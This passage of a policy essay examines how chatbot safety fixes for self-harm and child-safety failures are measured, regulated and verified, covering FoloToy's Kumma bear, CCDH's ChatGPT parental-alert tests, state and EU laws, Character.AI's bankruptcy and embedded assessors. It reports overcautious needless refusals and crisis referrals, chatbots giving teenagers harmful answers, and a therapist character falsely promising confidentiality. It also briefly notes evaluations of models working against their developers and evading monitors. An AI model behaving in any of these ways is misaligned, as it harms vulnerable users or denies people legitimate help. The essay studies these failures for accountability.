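| Before the repair | 13% | 4% |
| Repair A | 1% | 38% |
| Repair B | 2% | 6% |

Suppose a million conversations touch on the subject and 10,000 of them are risky. Repair A would prevent 1,200 harmful answers but add about 337,000 needless refusals or referrals, while Repair B would prevent 1,100 and add about 20,000. Anyone who checked only for harmful answers would rate Repair A slightly higher.

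Whether preventing another 100 harmful answers is worth that tradeoff depends on what the chatbot does in ordinary conversations. An unneeded hotline number takes a reader only a few seconds to skip. But readers could quickly start ignoring the number if chatbots offer it too readily, as ChatGPT did by regularly giving crisis resources to teenagers who asked about ADHD. Refusing to talk to someone who is grieving does much more harm, so I would count refusals and referrals separately.

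### What companies publish

OpenAI and Anthropic release documents called system cards with their new models, and these have included scores on self-harm prompts alongside an earlier model's. These comparisons are the closest thing to the sixth step that large companies routinely publish. But the companies choose the prompts and how to judge the responses, so a reader usually can't tell whether the tests cover a failure that an outsider reported. Outsiders can run OpenAI's MentalHealthBench themselves, but it began with experts' scenarios rather than users' complaints.

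Developers could usefully publish one line for each serious outside report they accept, giving the date and the rate of the reported harm before the repair, after the repair and on the current model. I know of no large developer that does this.

### FoloToy's talking bear

The case of FoloToy, a small Singapore toy company, shows how far a public repair can go without any such line. Murray, Cross and colleagues' *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, published that November by the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, included tests of toys with built-in chatbots. One was FoloToy's Kumma, a $99 teddy bear that used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Kumma told the testers where to find knives and matches. It also discussed sex at length and, according to the testers' account in The Washington Times (2025), became more graphic after they had introduced a single topic.

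FoloToy didn't dispute the findings. CP24's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025) reported that FoloToy's chief executive, Larry Wang, told CNN the company had withdrawn Kumma and its other AI toys and was conducting an internal audit. OpenAI told the consumer group that it had suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies. One set of tests thus led both the toy's maker and the supplier of its model to act without an order from a regulator. FoloToy later described the pause as a choice, not a regulatory requirement.

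FoloToy soon announced that after "rigorous review, testing, and reinforcement" it had begun gradually restoring sales, with stronger content moderation and new safety rules delivered through its cloud system. eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reports that the news agency AFP then found the Kumma bear on sale again.

AFP's check confirms that FoloToy's Kumma bear went back on sale, but not that the company fixed it. A parent would want to know how often Kumma failed the consumer group's test conversations before and after the audit. Futurism's *Bear Market* describes the prompting behind the worst answers as persistent but simple, so a re-test should include long conversations as well as single questions. It should also use a bear bought from a shop, because FoloToy can change the rules from its servers, and a bear tested in November may not behave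 like one given at Christmas.

### Three uses for a regulator

A regulator can use a test as a reason to ask a company questions, as a reason to open an investigation, or as proof that the company broke the law. Each use needs better evidence than the one before, because a mistake costs more. Let p be the probability that the finding is true, C the cost of acting if it is false, and B the cost of doing nothing if it is true. Acting is worthwhile when

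p > C / (B + C)

A needless letter takes up some of a company's staff time. If staying silent about a real danger would do 19 times as much harm, a regulator should write whenever the chance that the finding is true exceeds 5%. An investigation takes months of work on both sides. If failing to investigate a real danger would do only twice as much harm as a needless investigation, the threshold is 33%. For a fine, the law sets the minimum, and in most American civil cases the breach must be more likely than not.

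| Use | What the test must document | What it can leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Asking questions | A full transcript or recording, the date, the product, the age on the account, and the fact that the user was invented | How often the failure happens |
| Opening an investigation | All of that, plus the number of tries and harmful answers, the rule for judging, a replication by someone else, the company's reply, and the legal duty in question | The exact rate and the cause |
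| Proving a breach | All of that, plus prompts and a rule fixed in advance, accounts that a witness can vouch for, unaltered records, the version in use, and the company's own logs | Only what the law doesn't ask about |

The letter that 28 attorneys general sent to Meta in 2025 fits the first row. The Wall Street Journal had published no rate, but the officials were only asking for answers. Reuters' two rounds of Grok tests come closer to the second row, because Reuters reported counts, compared Grok with rival chatbots and gave xAI a chance to respond.

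The evidence needed for the third row depends on the wording of the law. If a law or court order forbids an output, one authenticated example can prove a breach. If it requires "reasonable efforts", even a good company will have some failures, and the regulator has to show that the rate was too high or the effort too small. A newspaper can supply an authenticated example, but showing that the rate was too high or the effort too small usually takes the company's records, or tests that the regulator runs itself, as Ofcom did with X.

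### Two parents who got no alert

In an October 2026 test, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which renamed itself the Center for Countering Digital Harm that year, registered four free ChatGPT accounts to 13-year-olds in the United States, Britain, Ireland and Canada. It linked each to a parent's account and waited at least a day. Brinsa reports in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that researchers then asked ChatGPT the same 30 questions from each account, covering suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, and started a new conversation for each question.

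The testers judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful (41%). They then followed up on each of the 71 safe answers, pressing for up to 20 minutes, which brought the harmful total to 98 (82%). The British and Irish parents received an alert within 15 minutes of the first questions about self-harm, but the American and Canadian parents had received none five days after testing ended.

The testers addressed two of OpenAI's earlier objections by using the consumer app rather than the developer interface and by waiting a day, much longer than the three hours OpenAI says an alert needs after linking. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and argued that researchers don't apply the method consistently across AI products. That is a reason not to rank ChatGPT against its rivals, but it doesn't explain why neither inbox received an alert.

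I think this result is more than enough for a regulator to ask questions, but it is far from proof about the alert system as a whole. Two alerts from four accounts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The split between Europe and North America is also weak evidence that country matters, because if two of the four accounts received alerts at random, both would be on the same side of the Atlantic a third of the time.

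OpenAI could look up the American and Canadian conversations and establish whether its software missed them, a reviewer saw them and decided against an alert, or a message failed to arrive. Each fault needs a different repair, and they would be hard to tell apart through more outside testing.

### What the laws ask for

Four official measures apply most directly to chatbots and self-harm. Some require companies to take precautions and others require them to supply information, but none generally requires an independent party to verify a fix.

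| Measure | Status | Main duty | Must someone independent verify a fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026; annual reports start on 1 July 2027 | Keep and publish a protocol for preventing self-harm content, including crisis referrals | No |
| New York's AI companion law | In force since 5 November 2025 | Make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services | No |
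| EU AI Act, duties for the most capable general-purpose models | In force since August 2025; the Commission can enforce them since August 2026 | Report serious incidents and possible corrective measures | No, though the Commission can evaluate a model |
| US Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Orders issued to seven companies in September 2025 | Answer questions about testing, monitoring and effects on children | No |

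California's law, signed in October 2025, lets an injured person sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Legislators removed a requirement for regular third-party audits from an early version of the bill. Companies' annual reports will instead include how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year.

The number of referrals is a poor measure of safety. Two chatbots might each talk to 10,000 people in crisis. The first refers 9,000 of them and nobody else. The second refers only 4,000 of them, but also refers 6,000 people who were in no danger. The second company would report 10,000 referrals and the first 9,000, so the worse chatbot would look safer. California could fix this by also asking for the two rates in Northlight's table, measured on conversations that the companies don't choose.

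New York's attorney general enforces the state's law and can seek up to $15,000 a day. Because the law requires "reasonable efforts," a single bad transcript is unlikely to settle a case. But if a re-test showed a company that its repair had failed and the company did nothing, it would have trouble arguing that its efforts were reasonable. The company might also argue that the law doesn't cover its product. The law applies to systems designed to simulate a continuing human relationship, which describes a companion app more clearly than a general assistant such as ChatGPT.

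The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents depends on harm, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health. A staged conversation with an invented teenager harms nobody, so the same answer may be reportable when a real user acts on it but not when a tester finds it first. The act sets stricter deadlines, generally 15 days, for "high-risk" systems, which don't normally include general-purpose chatbots. The companies responsible for the largest models must also evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The Commission could treat a well-documented re-test as a reason to use its own powers.

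The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, sent its orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It used a power to study an industry without accusing anyone of a breach, so this is a very formal version of the first use in the table. The agency rightly asked, among other things, how the companies test for harm before and after release. But such studies are slow. The agency ordered information from social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. At that pace, any findings would describe chatbots that the companies had long since replaced.

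A regulator that accepts a company's promise to repair a flaw could require a test within 30 days, on prompts the company has not seen, comparing how often the flaw occurs before and after the repair. The same test would be repeated after the next major release. This modest condition requires no new theory of liability, and the yearly audits in Meta's proposed settlement with the states suggest that companies will sometimes agree to something similar.

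### Testers' conversations in a bankruptcy court

Character Technologies, one of the seven companies, makes Character.AI, an app in which people talk to invented characters. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Two days later, 40 attorneys general filed a notice with the court. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), they asked for protections for children and for users' private conversations in any sale.

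Some of the evidence came from testers. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, traces one quotation to the notice. A character posing as a therapist had told testers from the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America that anything they shared "stays just between you and me". Brinsa describes a second passage in a public filing, in which a character who gave his age as 21 assured a tester posing as a 12-year-old that "no one can see us". Both accounts describe quoted lines, so they don't show that the court has the testers' full transcripts.

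Quoted lines were enough for this purpose. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes the document as a notice and reservation of rights, not a lawsuit or formal objection, and says its descriptions of outside tests are the states' own summaries. Those summaries included Common Sense Media's rating of the app as an "Unacceptable" risk for teenagers. To prove that the company had deceived or endangered users, a state would need complete conversations and someone to testify about how the testers obtained them. When the states filed the notice, only Kentucky had sued.

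The testers had recorded the therapist chatbot's promise as a false reassurance. Once the conversations were for sale, a few lines of their transcript were used in an argument about who might own real users' confessions. On 20 November the states formally objected to the proposed sale and asked the judge to exclude certain sensitive data and models trained on it. Giella (2026), in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, counts 41 states and the District of Columbia in the coalition by late November.

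Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*, reported that the auction was set for 1 December and would include the chats of 2.1 million minors. The only bidder the company had disclosed for that package had been formed a day before the company chose it.

The case also shows why voluntary fixes may not last. Character.AI had removed open-ended chat for under-18s in 2025 and called its measures "extraordinary steps" that were in many respects more conservative than its peers'. The states replied that the restriction missed teenagers the company had not identified as minors, did not cover a feature called Stories, and was "voluntary and could be rolled back at any time, including by a purchaser". A court could require a buyer to keep the restriction and order the same tests before the sale and a month after it.

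### What embedded assessors can check

Outsiders can measure how a chatbot behaves, but they can't see how many people encountered a failure or why a fix worked. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting independent assessors work inside the companies, and these assessors could in principle provide that information.

On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six METR staff received this access and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

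| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | Agreed separately for each project; Transluce states that its own is not employee-like |
| Subjects so far | Whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, and the related risks | Whether models work against their developers, and whether safeguards and monitors would notice |
| Length | METR's first assessment took just over eleven weeks | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
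| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can redact non-public information | Assessors publish, but OpenAI can request redactions |
| What assessors may disclose about limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | Apollo and Transluce may explain how restrictions affected their conclusions |

METR's first results show how inside access helps assessors. For the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), its assessors compared Anthropic's public report with a private version and other internal data. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in question had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report could have suspected this but would have had little evidence.

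The companion study shows a drawback of relying on confidential evidence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessors held about fifteen interviews, saw internal figures on computing power and staffing, and took no payment. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential details from helping its competitors move faster. That is a legitimate concern about training methods, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't check.

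OpenAI's terms are tighter. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI approves the staff and decides on each request for further access, and that Transluce may not publish results about models used only inside the company. An unredacted report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Mowshowitz also quotes Apollo's terms, under which Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may, however, disclose that OpenAI refused.

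None of the projects announced so far covers dangerous answers to users in distress, though the same access would suit that subject well. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model. Parental alerts are a good example. An assessor with the right records could establish why two parents heard nothing in October, recalculate Meta's 0.02% figure, or find out whether OpenAI's teenage users really saw more hotlines in the weeks when the Youth AI Safety Institute saw fewer.

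Redaction should also cause less trouble here than in METR's study of research speed, because knowing the rates of harmful responses before and after a repair would hardly help a competitor build a better model. A company could reasonably withhold users' conversations and the workings of its filters, but it would struggle to justify redacting those rates.

Access alone doesn't make a test reliable, however. When Anthropic announced its arrangement, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Transluce also writes that embedded assessments "cannot supplant other forms of public transparency, accountability, and oversight". An assessor at Northlight could count every user who had received the answer Ben found, but someone outside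 Northlight would still have to open the app on an ordinary phone and check that the fix had reached it.
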